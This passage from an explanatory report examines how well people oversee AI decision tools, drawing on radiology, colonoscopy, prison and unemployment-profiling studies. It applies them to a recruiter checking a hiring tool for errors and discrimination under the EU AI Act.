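The last column weights the two rates by the test's mix of 28 correct and 12 wrong suggestions. Somebody who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. By this calculation, only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. The others missed most of the system's errors and disagreed with about a fifth of its correct suggestions.

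The figures probably overstate what happens in a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, warns against applying them directly to practice, because the system was not a real product and was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. A flawless start followed by a 30% error rate is close to a worst case, because the radiologists learn to trust the system before it starts making mistakes. They also saw a suggestion with every image, so it is unknown how they would have rated the same images without one. Part of the 60-point drop among the inexperienced radiologists may therefore come from losing good advice rather than from receiving bad advice.

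The 2025 follow-up *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* fills that gap. Nine readers judged 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. In some scans, the AI marked a harmless oddity in a blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the vessel wall. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 63.3% of the time without AI, but only 23.3% of the time with the false mark on the screen. The rate fell from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers.

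Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, so the experts' apparent immunity may be due to chance. It also concerns only false marks on healthy vessels, and an expert might still overlook an aneurysm that the AI failed to mark. But experience gave people some protection in both experiments. An employer should therefore be wary of having its most junior recruiter review AI decisions, even if the work looks like clicking "confirm".

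*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. The awareness of automation bias that Article 14 calls for may therefore not be enough to stop people from following wrong outputs.

People who change their minds after seeing an AI's output aren't always deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they revised their assessments of mammograms. When they changed a rating, they were about as likely to say that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked as that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, trust in the AI was the main reason. An AI that agrees with a recruiter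 can therefore make her more certain without giving her any new information about an applicant.

### A screening programme in which the combination worked

Radiologists did much better with AI in MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

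There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference may be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that the new procedure was at most 20% worse, and it did. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, and standard screening detected 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), an earlier analysis of about 80,000 of the women, found that the AI procedure needed 44.3% fewer readings.

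The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about a tenth of all examinations. For scores of 8 and above, the software could mark suspicious spots. Radiologists saw the score from the start but first read the images without the marks. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone, and they could refer doubtful cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

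The supposed AI in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment proposed an answer that a radiologist could accept instead of finding her own. In MASAI, by contrast, about 70% of examinations came with a score and no marks, so the radiologist had to search the image herself. The score also directed the second reader's time to the images most likely to show cancer. But some of MASAI's better result must come from better software, because it used a mature product trained and tested on more than 200,000 examinations, while Dratsch and colleagues used deliberate mistakes.

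MASAI compared whole procedures, so it can't show which feature of the workflow helped most. Trials that arranged the work differently give some clues. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as an independent third reader and the two radiologists couldn't see its results. In another trial, by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, no human read the low-risk images.

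| Trial | Who reads the images | When people see the AI's result | Outcome compared with ordinary double reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | One or two radiologists read every image | Score at the start, marks after a first look | More cancers detected, no more false alarms, 44.3% fewer readings |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two radiologists read every image | After both have read, when high-risk cases go to a joint meeting | Better results |
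| Elías-Cabot and colleagues | Nobody reads the low-risk images | The AI sorts the images first and supports decisions on the rest | Over 60% less work, but the trial did not establish that the procedure was no worse |

The last result does not prove harm. With ordinary digital mammography, the partly automated procedure found 1.6 more cancers per 1,000 women, though it also led to more women being called back for further tests. But in the two of these three trials with clearly good results, at least one person looked at every image.

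The logistics company could copy much of this. Its tool would sort applications by how doubtful they are instead of rejecting people, a recruiter would read every application at least once, and two would read the doubtful ones. But the company should not expect MASAI's savings, which were possible because two radiologists used to read every mammogram. If the company bought its tool so that nobody would have to read most applications, reading them all would add work.

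### Whether people with AI beat the better of the two

MASAI did not test the software without a radiologist, so it can't show whether people and AI together did better than the AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) examined that question by pooling over 300 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which researchers usually consider small. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse, as we would expect from the break-even condition for hits and false alarms.

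Two years later, the same three researchers published a much larger synthesis (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*), which covered only generative AI, such as chatbots, and drew 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. An employer that runs a pilot can easily make the same omission. It may then find that recruiters decide better with the tool than without it, but not learn that they are overriding some of the tool's good decisions.

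The 2026 paper also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. This is only a correlation across studies, and the experiments that divided the work may differ from the rest in other ways. MASAI's triage is a related idea, since the software sets how many people should look at an image and those people decide what the image shows.

AI agents did nearly all the work for this synthesis, from finding papers to extracting numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. The agents may have missed studies or misread designs, but the main pattern matches that of the 2024 analysis, which used almost entirely different experiments.

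Neither synthesis justifies removing the human overseer, because the results varied greatly between experiments and an average over all kinds of tasks can't predict what will happen with one screening tool. But the findings do count against assuming that human review always improves the outcome, so an employer has to check whether it does with its own tool and staff.

### What override records from public offices reveal

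In an experiment, researchers know which outputs are wrong, but an office that uses a scoring tool usually knows only whether its staff followed the score, and even that information can be vague.

In Poland's profiling of the unemployed, frontline staff entered people's answers during a computer-based interview. Software scored each answer from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, and the total determined the person's category. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. An article published by HIIG, a German research institute for internet and society, reports that 2% of people landed in the first category, 65% in the second and 33% in the third, and that the rules made it difficult to change anyone's category.

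In such a system, a low override rate would be weak evidence of what the staff thought. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Many advisers presumably accepted categories they had little faith in.

Prisons in Catalonia have used a tool called RisCanvi for about 15 years to estimate a prisoner's risk of reoffending. Staff make the final assessment and can disagree with the algorithm. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* reports that staff assessments nevertheless seem to match the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. Eticas Foundation's *RisCanvi, an algorithm* also says that staff mostly seem to accept the result by default. Both descriptions are hedged, and neither is a measured override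 rate.

People who know the system well interpret this agreement differently. The legal scholar Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias has led professionals using tools such as RisCanvi to disregard their own judgement. The computer scientist Carlos Castillo found the tool about as accurate as human experts and more lenient, according to ICREA's *Carlos Castillo Ocaranza*. If Castillo is right, staff who usually agree with the tool may be reaching the same conclusion on their own, or sensibly relying on a tool that is as good as they are.

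The agreement rate can't settle this dispute because it combines people who judged the case and agreed, people who didn't judge it, and people who disagreed but found it too difficult or risky to object. Only the first group is doing what oversight requires.

Wrong risk scores are also hard to identify. Eticas cites a Catalan study of 410 prisoners on temporary release, in which 42.7% of those rated medium or high risk did not reoffend. Staff who left these ratings unchanged did not necessarily make a mistake, because a medium rating means that many such people will not reoffend. Writing about Poland, Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that outsiders often can't tell whether the statistical models behind such algorithms were applied correctly, because access is restricted.

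An override rate is more informative when the employer also knows how often the tool is wrong. The recruiter's hit rate, meaning the share of the tool's errors she catches, can't be higher than her override rate divided by the tool's error rate. If she reverses 3% of decisions and the tool gets 8% wrong, she catches at most 37.5% of the errors, and fewer if some of her reversals were mistaken. If the tool gets only 1% wrong, at least two-thirds of her reversals overturned correct decisions. The same override rate can therefore mean that she intervenes too little or too much, depending on the tool.

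It also helps to know which cases workers override. According to Euronews (2024), the Spanish firm Dribia audited RisCanvi using ministry data from 2015 to 2020 and found that the algorithm failed to identify prisoners under 30 who had been violent in prison as likely to reoffend. Good overseers would depart from the score more often for these prisoners than for others. The recruiter's screening tool is known to be weak on people with long career gaps. If she overrides it no more often for them than for everyone else, she is probably not using what she knows about it.

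### Rare errors and selective review

People find it hard to keep looking for something that almost never appears, and breast screening is an extreme example. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) notes that radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most without any sign of cancer. In the standard group of MASAI's earlier analysis, radiologists found about five cancers per 1,000 women. If 1% of a recruitment tool's outputs are wrong, the recruiter overseeing it is looking for errors that are only about twice as common as those cancers.

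Selective review raises the share of errors among the cases a person checks. In earlier studies of the software used in MASAI, the 10% of examinations with the highest scores contained 87–90% of the cancers that screening detected. If screening detected five cancers among 1,000 women, more than four would be among the 100 women with the highest scores and fewer than one among the other 900. Cancer is therefore at least 60 times as common in the high-scoring group, which gets two readers.

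However, only 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had not caught, were in that top tenth in the same studies. The score was therefore least helpful for the cancers where radiologists most needed help. The same could happen in hiring if the company filters decisions by the tool's own confidence. The recruiter should therefore also review a random sample of the decisions that the filter marks as safe, and check any that look suspicious for reasons that don't come from the tool, such as an unusual type of licence.

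The evidence for selective review is good in breast screening, where a large randomised trial included it. Its use in hiring is an extrapolation.

### Time pressure and rotation

A recruiter who has a minute per application can't compare the tool's reasons with the CV, however skilled she is. Employers often ask people to work faster, but the MASAI trial reduced the number of readings instead. The trial counted readings but didn't time them, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists used the freed time to look more carefully.

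More time alone doesn't solve the problem. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had more than twelve minutes for each written case, and wrong advice still misled them. The recruiter needs enough time for a proper check, but she also has to use it to read the application instead of the tool's summary. An employer could show her the original CV on the main screen and put the summary behind a click.

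Rotation means the recruiter alternates between reviewing the tool's decisions and other work, or takes turns with a colleague. It could help against boredom, which Sterz and colleagues identify as a threat to self-control. But the case for it rests on reasoning about attention, and none of the trials above compared reviewers who rotated with those who did not. Rotation costs little, so an employer can reasonably try it and see whether the hit rate on seeded errors falls less towards the end of the day.

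Rotation shouldn't leave each person with too little practice. Twelve of the 16 radiologists in the MASAI trial read at least 5,000 cases a year. If ten recruiters each review the tool's decisions for one hour a month, none of them will learn where the tool tends to fail.

### Deciding before seeing the output

The order in which people receive information affects how they use it. Someone who sees "rejected" before reading a CV may read it looking for reasons to reject the candidate, and most CVs contain some. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less while inspecting the bowel with AI. If the doctors were waiting for the software to mark something, they would likely have missed anything it didn't mark.

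The remedy is to have the person judge before seeing the AI's output. In the MASAI trial, radiologists looked at the images before they saw any of the AI's marks, and in ScreenTrustCAD they gave their verdict without the AI. Both trials had good results, but neither compared this order with the reverse, so the evidence for judging first is indirect.

People who judge first can still give up a correct answer, as the 46 physicians often did after seeing an LLM's answer. But judging first leaves a record of when the tool changed the recruiter's mind. A short note on her reasons would help show whether the tool's output alerted her to something she had missed or she merely gave in.

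Professionals seem open to working in this order. In focus groups for *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), people who assess offenders could not foresee a fully automated system but saw a use for algorithms in double-checking particularly difficult cases. Double-checking requires them to form a view before consulting the algorithm.

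The main drawback is that the tool saves no reading time if the recruiter decides on all 2,000 weekly applications before she looks at its answers. The company could reserve this method for borderline cases, a random sample, and new kinds of job where nobody yet knows how well the tool works.

### Accountability

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested that automation bias can decrease if users feel accountable for their own decisions, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). He also proposed showing the probability of each output and teaching users how the system reasons. His experiment didn't test any of these suggestions.

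The effect of accountability depends on what people are accountable for. A prison official who overrides a high risk score and releases someone who then commits a violent crime will have to explain herself, but if she keeps a harmless person in prison because of the score, she will probably never hear about it. More accountability could therefore lead her to agree with the tool more often rather than judge better. The recruiter is in a similar position, since people can see her bad hires but not her wrong rejections.

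An employer can correct this by asking workers to explain the decisions they confirm as well as those they reverse. Each week, for example, the recruiter might have to explain five of each, chosen at random afterwards. She can't know which ones she will have to defend, so she has some reason to take care with all of them.

MASAI instead instructed radiologists to recall every woman whose score was in the highest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. This made recall the default, and radiologists needed a good reason to override it. The trial reported no separate results for this rule, so its effect is unknown. A company could similarly make an interview the default for applicants whom the tool rejects despite a valid licence and recent experience, and require the recruiter to record a reason for any exception. That would protect suitable applicants even on days when the recruiter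 is tired, though some interviews would be wasted.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

Overseers can catch errors only if they can still do the task themselves. They may get worse at it if the tool does most of the work for years. Budzyń and colleagues found some evidence of this among doctors who examine the bowel by colonoscopy, looking for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer.

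In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced AI that marks suspicious growths during colonoscopies. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from about three months before the introduction with 648 from about three months afterwards, all done without AI. The same 19 doctors, who had an average of 27.6 years of experience, performed them. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

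The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Budzyń and colleagues list several possibilities. The most serious is that the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have been busier, and the patients may have been different. Detection also fell most at the centres where it had been highest, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

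Other results in the paper fit loss of skill less well. Even with the AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower share than they had found without it in the first period. Patients in the second period having fewer adenomas could explain this, although the difference was small enough to be chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, barely changed.

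The study drew several published replies. In a letter that shares the study's main title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may redirect their attention when a tool reliably takes over part of a task. They consider this "skill reallocation" unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off and separate audits of performance with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and two colleagues call their own study hypothesis-generating and ask for clinical trials to determine whether the effect is real.

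A better-designed study has since found no such effect. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of the AI |
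|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but their later performance was about the same as at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. Neither group got significantly worse. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the differing results don't come from opposing groups of researchers.

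The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, which is nearly as large as the fall in Poland. Several of the inexperienced doctors also performed few procedures in the last phase. The two studies don't settle whether a few months of using AI harms experienced people's skills, and neither followed anyone for as many years as a recruiter might use a screening tool.

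The Polish study does not support the popular remedy of practising without AI. After AI was introduced, the doctors still worked without it in nearly half of their procedures, so if their skills really declined, that much practice did not prevent it. If there was no decline, the study offers no reason to prescribe the practice. It may still help someone who would otherwise never work unaided, which is a realistic prospect for the recruiter.

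She could decide on 20 applications a month without the tool, which would take less than two hours at five minutes each. The panel of experienced recruiters could judge the same applications. After a year, comparing her 240 decisions with the panel's would show whether her own judgement has declined. The company could then look at her results on seeded errors to distinguish a loss of skill from deference to the tool. If her skill has declined, she needs to spend more time reading applications and less time confirming decisions.

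## Noticing unfair outputs

A recruiter who catches most of the tool's errors may still let it discriminate, because an unfair output may not look wrong when she reads it by itself.

Suppose the logistics company's tool accepts 30% of the men who apply and 24% of the women, although the two groups are equally well qualified. For every 100 women who apply, it rejects 76, six more than it would at the men's rate. Nothing in the applications shows which six. They are probably borderline cases that a sensible recruiter could have decided either way. If the tool accepts borderline men and rejects borderline women, even a panel of experienced recruiters might not call any single decision a mistake. A recruiter who reads one application at a time won't see the unfairness, because seeing it requires comparing the groups. Seeded errors can't test whether she would notice it, since each has a right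 answer that doesn't depend on the other applications.

Fairness also has no agreed measure comparable to the declared accuracy figure. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* raises the question of whether the provider's interpretation of fairness would bind the deployer's overseer, which the Act does not specify.

### Professionals who knew that the AI discriminated

The Joint Research Centre experiment that the EDPS cites tested whether professionals make up for a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to play the applicants, who added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" model used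 each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality, while a "fair" model left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. 460 decided without AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic, so the screen could show two pluses for being a man and two minuses for being a woman. The researchers told the professionals which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

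The warning did not measurably change how often people followed the advice. When the AI clearly favoured one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and they followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one. Without AI, they tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the preference for women but not the one for Germans. The generic AI, which strongly favoured men and to a lesser extent Germans, made people less likely to choose women and Italians.

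How far it shifted their gender preference is less clear. The conference paper says that the preference for women turned into discrimination against women. The summary of the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), says the same, but one chapter says only that discrimination against men decreased.

These professionals failed differently from the radiologists in the mammography experiment, who followed most of the wrong suggestions. They ignored a great deal of advice, which would look like vigorous oversight in an employer's records, but they did not direct their overrides at the unfairness. They overrode the fair AI partly to choose the kind of applicant they preferred, and followed the generic AI more often when it favoured the same kind of applicant they did. Overriding did not improve their results either. The applicants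 whom human-resources professionals hired had solved about 60 sums on average, with or without AI. Always following the generic AI would have raised that to 65, and always following the fair one to 61.

### What the participants said guided them

The professionals' average answer was 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2.5 meant that fairness and efficiency mattered equally. They said they relied about equally on reason and instinct, and cared more about making correct decisions than fast ones. They rated interview performance, income and education as the most important characteristics and gender as the least important, but only 17% called gender irrelevant and only 10% called nationality irrelevant.

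Such answers don't reliably show what people did. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed it. More worrying for oversight, people with the generic AI thought it was as fair as others thought the fair AI was, even though the researchers had told them how it worked.

Thirteen participants also gave interviews. They generally thought their role was to represent their employer and put its interests first when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," one of them said. Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

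The experiment resembles the recruiter's job only in part. The work was adding numbers rather than driving a forklift, and nobody asked the participants to look for discrimination. Their pay rewarded performance, and the discriminatory AI was the better predictor. The results therefore show what professionals do with a discriminatory tool when they pursue ordinary business goals. A trained overseer explicitly told to protect applicants might do better, but an employer that appoints a recruiter and leaves her hiring targets unchanged should expect similar results.

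### How many decisions it takes to see a gap

Langer and colleagues apply signal detection theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. In the running example, working harder on single cases won't help the recruiter much, because fair and unfair rejections of borderline women look almost the same. Her sensitivity is therefore close to zero, and greater suspicion would only make her reverse more rejections of both kinds.

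Counting decisions by group produces a much clearer signal. A significance test has its own hit and false-alarm rates. At the usual 5% level, it raises a false alarm in 5% of samples when there is no gap. Its power is its hit rate, the chance that it detects a gap of a given size. For 80% power with acceptance rates of 30% and 24%, the number of applicants needed in each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ (0.30 − 0.24)² ≈ 855

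The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. The middle term reflects how much acceptance rates vary by chance. The last term is the square of the gap, so smaller gaps are much harder to detect. If the rates were 30% and 27%, the company would need about 3,550 applicants per group.

The number of applications a recruiter reads in a month depends on her job. The table assumes 20 per working day if she also has other duties, and 450 a week if she only reviews applications. The company's count covers all 2,000 weekly decisions.

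| Who counts for a month | Decisions | Chance of detecting the gap if the groups are equally large | Chance if one applicant in ten belongs to the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter with other duties | 400 | 27% | 13% |
| Recruiter who only reviews | 1,950 | 85% | 46% |
| Company, from the tool's logs | about 8,700 | over 99% | 97% |

The recruiter with other duties would need more than four months to see 855 men and 855 women. The full-time reviewer sees enough applicants in four weeks, but she would have to know which group each one belongs to and keep a tally. Without a tally, a difference between 24 and 30 acceptances in a hundred is too small to notice. She would also need a random sample of the tool's decisions. A company that uses her time well sends her mostly doubtful rejections, and nobody can calculate acceptance rates from those.

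### Monitoring groups and informing the overseer

The organisation therefore has to count the outcomes itself. The analyst at the logistics company could compare acceptance rates every month for each type of job and each group the company has data on. If she makes 20 such comparisons at the 5% significance level, she should expect about one false alarm a month even if the tool is perfectly fair. She should therefore investigate a gap that appears once, and the company should act if it persists.

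A common measure is the impact ratio, the acceptance rate of one group divided by that of the most favoured group. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, note that people typically treat values below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. In the running example the true ratio is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. Even though the tool never changed, the ratio the analyst observes would fall below the threshold in about half of all months.

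Even a reliable gap doesn't prove that the tool treats equally suitable people differently. A tool might accept 80% of suitable applicants and 5% of unsuitable ones, whatever their gender. If 40% of the men and 30% of the women who apply are suitable, it accepts 35% of the men and 27.5% of the women, a ratio of 0.79. This tool is fair by the standard that compares equally suitable applicants, but suspect by the one that compares overall acceptance rates. Researchers have proposed more than fifty fairness metrics, according to Verheyden and colleagues, and many are incompatible with each other. The company has to choose between them before it looks at the results, and have its panel re-read applications from both groups when a gap appears.

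The analyst should count the final decisions as well as the tool's recommendations. If the recruiter overrides the tool's rejections more often for men than for equally suitable women, hiring will be unfair even if the tool is fair, as happened with nationality in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

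The recruiter then needs the results in a form she can use, such as "The tool accepts fewer women for depot jobs, and the panel found no difference in their qualifications." From this she knows which rejections deserve a second reading. She shouldn't close the gap by accepting a few more women each week, because she can't tell who was unfairly rejected and might pick the wrong people. If the gap persists, the company has to raise it with the provider and may have to suspend the tool under Article 26(5).

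Verheyden and colleagues tested whether people without technical training can use information about groups. They worked with human-resources experts to build a dashboard, then gave it to 35 human-resources employees and 35 job seekers. The dashboard showed results for a system that suggests vacancies to job seekers. The results were based on 10,000 invented candidates and had biases by age, gender and language fluency built in. Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group, and those who spent longer on the tasks did better.

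Their understanding was weaker. The median score on questions about how the dashboard and its metrics worked was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% after. How well people thought they understood depended on their previous familiarity with the subject rather than on what they knew. The study had no group without a dashboard. Participants also knew they were looking for a bias, so the study can't show how often they would wrongly flag a fair system. In an earlier trial with five people, users overlooked warnings that a group was too small for reliable results, so the researchers hid those results in the final version. An employer could do the same in the monthly summary it gives its recruiters.

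Small employers take longer to collect enough data. A firm with 100 applicants a month, half of them women, needs about 17 months to reach 855 in each group. The provider has far more data because it serves many customers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, 2026) examined recommendations by one vendor, pymetrics, that influenced hiring at 156 employers. The findings support the view that hiring algorithms can have an adverse impact, the American legal term for a selection practice that puts a protected group at a disadvantage. A small employer could ask its provider for pooled results of this kind.

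### What Article 4a allows

To compare groups, the company has to know which group each person belongs to. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Gender, age and nationality are not among them, so the company can compare men and women under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it can't simply do the same for ethnic minorities or people with disabilities.

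The 2024 Act let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. In July 2026 the European Union replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers and to providers of other AI systems. Recital 9 of the amendment gives the reason that bias can also result from what deployers do. A deployer may use the data only where this is strictly necessary to deal with biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. It must also meet all of these conditions:

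- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively;
- technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect it, for instance by replacing names with codes;
- only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls;
- no other party receives the data or gains access to it;
- the company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first;
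- its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

The permission removes a legal obstacle to looking for bias, but paragraph 2 states that it "does not create any obligation" to look. A company also has a reason not to look, because it may find evidence that rejected applicants could use against it and could then no longer say it knew of no problem. From December 2027, the general duty to monitor a high-risk system under Article 26(5) will put some pressure on companies to look, but it does not mention comparisons between groups.

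Article 4a doesn't provide data, either. Few application forms ask about ethnic origin, and applicants who fear discrimination have good reason not to answer. If the applicants who answer are different from those who don't, the comparison may be misleading.

The conditions are also hardest on small firms. The ban on access by others appears to prevent them from sending sensitive data to the provider for a pooled analysis, and they may have to delete it long before they have enough to analyse. They could perhaps keep or share totals that don't identify anyone. Under the access rule, the recruiter should not see applicants' ethnic origin while she decides on their applications, so she can't detect ethnic discrimination herself and her employer has to tell her about it.

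A company can sometimes avoid using sensitive data by testing the tool with altered applications. The idea comes from audits in which researchers send employers matched applications that differ only in a detail such as the name. The analyst could run 200 old applications through the tool twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. If 12 decisions change and all 12 favour the man's version, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is about 1 in 2,000. This test needs far fewer cases than comparing groups, because it compares each application with itself. But it finds only unfairness that the altered detail triggers, so it would miss a tool that disadvantages mothers by penalising career gaps.

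### Plainly unfair reasons in a single case

People can still sometimes recognise an unfair reason when they see one. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) mentions a 2018 report that an internal recruiting tool at Amazon had learned to penalise CVs containing the word "women's". A recruiter who saw that word listed as a reason for rejection could object without data on 855 applicants per group.

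But she has to notice the unfair output first. A score of 62 doesn't show which words lowered it, and many unfair reasons sound respectable. "Interrupted employment" might be a fair concern about one applicant and still exclude many women who took time off to raise children. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a monitor that flags possibly unfair outputs to the overseer, which could help her notice cases she would otherwise miss.

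Workers may also miss unfairness when they can see the reason for an output. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the screen showed the generic AI's grades for gender and nationality. The gender grades only marginally influenced professionals' choices, perhaps because many discounted them, but the nationality grades shifted choices towards Germans. People may object to the kinds of discrimination they have learned to recognise and overlook others.

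The company can help by listing reasons for rejection that the recruiter must never accept, such as gender, nationality, pregnancy or membership of a women's club, and by requiring her to report any she finds. A tool that penalises a word in one CV probably does so in others, so after each report the analyst can search the logs for everyone the tool rejected for the same reason.

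## Judging chatbots and AI agents

The logistics company's screening tool does one job, so an analyst can count its errors and search its logs for a pattern. The same recruiter probably also has a general-purpose chatbot that can summarise a CV, draft a job advert or translate a reference. She has to judge the chatbot too, and most of what she knows about the screening tool won't help.

A screening tool can have a single declared accuracy, such as 92%, because it makes only one kind of decision. An assistant's accuracy depends on the task. It might be right 99% of the time when it translates references and 70% of the time when it works out whether a foreign licence covers a forklift. A recruiter who has used it for months on references may trust it just as much on licences without noticing that this is a different task. Its accuracy can also differ between tasks that look the same to her.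 For example, it may read the dates in a one-column CV perfectly but mix them up when they are in a sidebar.

A chatbot's style gives a worker little warning that an answer may be wrong. A colleague who isn't sure about an expiry date usually hesitates, but a chatbot can present an invented date as confidently as a real one. What the worker learns about the chatbot may also go out of date, because the vendor can replace the model behind it without changing its name or screen.

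An AI agent takes actions itself, such as opening files, changing records or sending emails. It often works in long chains of steps, where small error rates add up. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 20 steps without a mistake only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), assuming that mistakes are unrelated and the agent never corrects them. An agent that checks its own work will do better, but an early mistake may still not show in a tidy final result. Many agents ask for approval before they act, so the recruiter has to judge dozens of intermediate steps as well as the result.

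### When a chatbot or an agent counts as high-risk

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, whether an AI system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. This follows from everything the provider publishes about the system, including sales material. If the provider presents an assistant as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses and the assistant is high-risk. Forbidding use in hiring in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's own examples promote that use.

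*European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm Hogan Lovells, calls this a very significant expansion that could bring both providers and deployers of chatbots and agents under the high-risk rules. Read literally, the passage would require the logistics company to have a competent overseer even for an assistant that only drafts its marketing posts, because the classification applies to the system and not to each use of it. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's description of the high-risk category as limited and proportionate, so the passage is worth checking in the final version.

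The vendor's wording also affects who has the provider's duties. A company that uses an assistant to shortlist job applicants takes on these duties under Article 25 if the vendor has consistently excluded hiring, but they stay with the vendor if it excluded nothing. Customers of vendors that exclude hiring therefore run the greater risk, and an employer should read the usage policy before its recruiters start experimenting. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026), a post on a legal blog, warns that a company can also become a provider by creating its own agent to sift CVs.

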